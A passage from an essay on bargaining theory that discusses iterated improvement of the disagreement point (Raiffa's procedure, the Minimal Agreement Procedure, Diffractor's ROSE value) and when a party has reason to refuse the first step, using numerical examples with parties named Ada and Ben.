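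The original fallback still affects the outcome, even though the process converges. If it had been (0.6, 0) instead of (0, 0), the first step would have led to (0.8, 0.4), the second to (0.858, 0.5), and the third to (0.862, 0.507), which is almost on the curve. The first party would get about 0.86 instead of 0.71. The parties therefore still have a reason to dispute the original fallback, although they no longer need to settle an endless series of further ones.

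In some negotiations, the steps arise without anybody agreeing to them. Suppose the parties face a deadline, lose almost nothing by waiting, and toss a coin each round to decide who makes the offer. Whoever makes the last offer can demand its favourite agreement, because the other side gets only the original fallback if it refuses. Before the last round, each side therefore expects the average of the two favourites, and that average serves as the fallback in the second-to-last round. The round before that has a still better fallback, and so on back to the beginning. *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems* (Imai and Salonen, 2012) divides the time before a deadline into more and more rounds. When the deadline is very near, the outcome is close to the discrete Raiffa solution. As the deadline moves further into the future, the outcome approaches a version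 of the Nash solution that reflects the parties' impatience. This process still requires somebody to set the deadline and toss the coins.

A similar idea applies when two parties favour different rules. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) proposed the Minimal Agreement Procedure, which improves the disagreement point at each stage and approaches the Pareto frontier. To see how a dispute over rules can shrink, suppose again that Ada favours Nash, which gives (7, 5), and Ben favours Kalai-Smorodinsky, which gives (6.4, 5.6). Both rules give Ada at least 6.4 and Ben at least 5, so they could take (6.4, 5) as their new fallback. The remaining surplus is only 0.6, and both rules divide it equally, so the agents agree on (6.7, 5.3) without either giving up its rule.

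Diffractor suggested a version of this for the ROSE value, the threat-resistant rule described earlier, which sometimes allows several outcomes. The agents would treat the choice among these outcomes as a new bargaining game and look for its ROSE outcomes. Every ROSE outcome must be at least as good for each agent as letting a randomly chosen agent decide, so an agent's worst outcome in the new game is much better than its worst outcome in the original. The agents can therefore promise each other at least their worst payoffs from the new game, even if the next round fails, and bargain again from there.

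If an agent refuses to continue at the third round, the agents carry out the fallback they reached in that round, which should already be close to the Pareto frontier. Agents short of time could stop at the tenth round and lose almost nothing.

Diffractor has not proved that the process works. With more than two players, it isn't clear how ROSE bargaining should work, whether its outcomes would still be better for everyone than a random dictator, or how to stop several opponents at once from taking more than their fair share. Diffractor is also unsure what the disagreement points would be. John Harsanyi had the same idea for the CoCo value, which can also have several equilibria in games where players cannot pay each other. Harsanyi thought that in large groups an outcome might last only because nobody could compute a nearby alternative to propose.

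The computation each round requires could also help end the regress between two agents. A commenter on Diffractor's earlier essay suggested that if each round narrows the range of possible fallbacks, one agent will eventually let the other choose, or accept a random choice, because the remaining difference is too small to justify the computation for another round. This seems plausible once that difference is 0.0004, but it doesn't help in the first round, when the range has not yet narrowed.

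### Refusing the first step

The first step in Raiffa's procedure guarantees each party 0.5 instead of nothing. Because the second party is guaranteed 0.5, the first can no longer get more than 0.866. A party that expected to do better than that without the guarantee has a reason to refuse it.

Suppose the first party wants (0.9, 0.44). If it takes every step of the procedure, it gets about 0.71. If it refuses and makes its demand with (0, 0) as the fallback, it gets 0.9 or nothing. It expects to do better by refusing if it thinks the other party is more than 79% likely to give way. If both parties think this about each other, neither takes the first step and both get nothing, even if the procedure would have converged quickly.

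Holding out becomes more tempting at later steps, but a failure to agree does far less harm. After the first step, a party that demands the most it can still get receives 0.866 if the other gives way and 0.5 if not, so the demand is worthwhile if the other is more than 57% likely to give way. After the second step, the threshold falls to 51%. A failure after the first step leaves the party 0.207 below the final payoff, and a failure after the second leaves it only 0.024 below.

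Ada and Ben cannot use this gradual approach, because their first coin toss, between X and Y, already puts them on the frontier at (6, 6). Agreeing to the toss would settle their whole dispute, so Ada will refuse if she expects (7, 5) from the status quo.

Ada and Ben could try a smaller first step, such as raising the fallback from mutual defection to (4, 4). That leaves X, Y and every lottery open and keeps the Nash solution at (6, 6), so an agent that plans to make the same demands either way has little reason to object. Raising Ben's fallback payoff above 4 would rule out X, and raising Ada's above 4 would rule out Y. If they would otherwise return to the status quo, even this step would weaken Ada's bargaining position. It would raise Ben's fallback payoff from 2 to 4, leave hers at 4, and move the Nash solution from (7, 5) to (6, 6).
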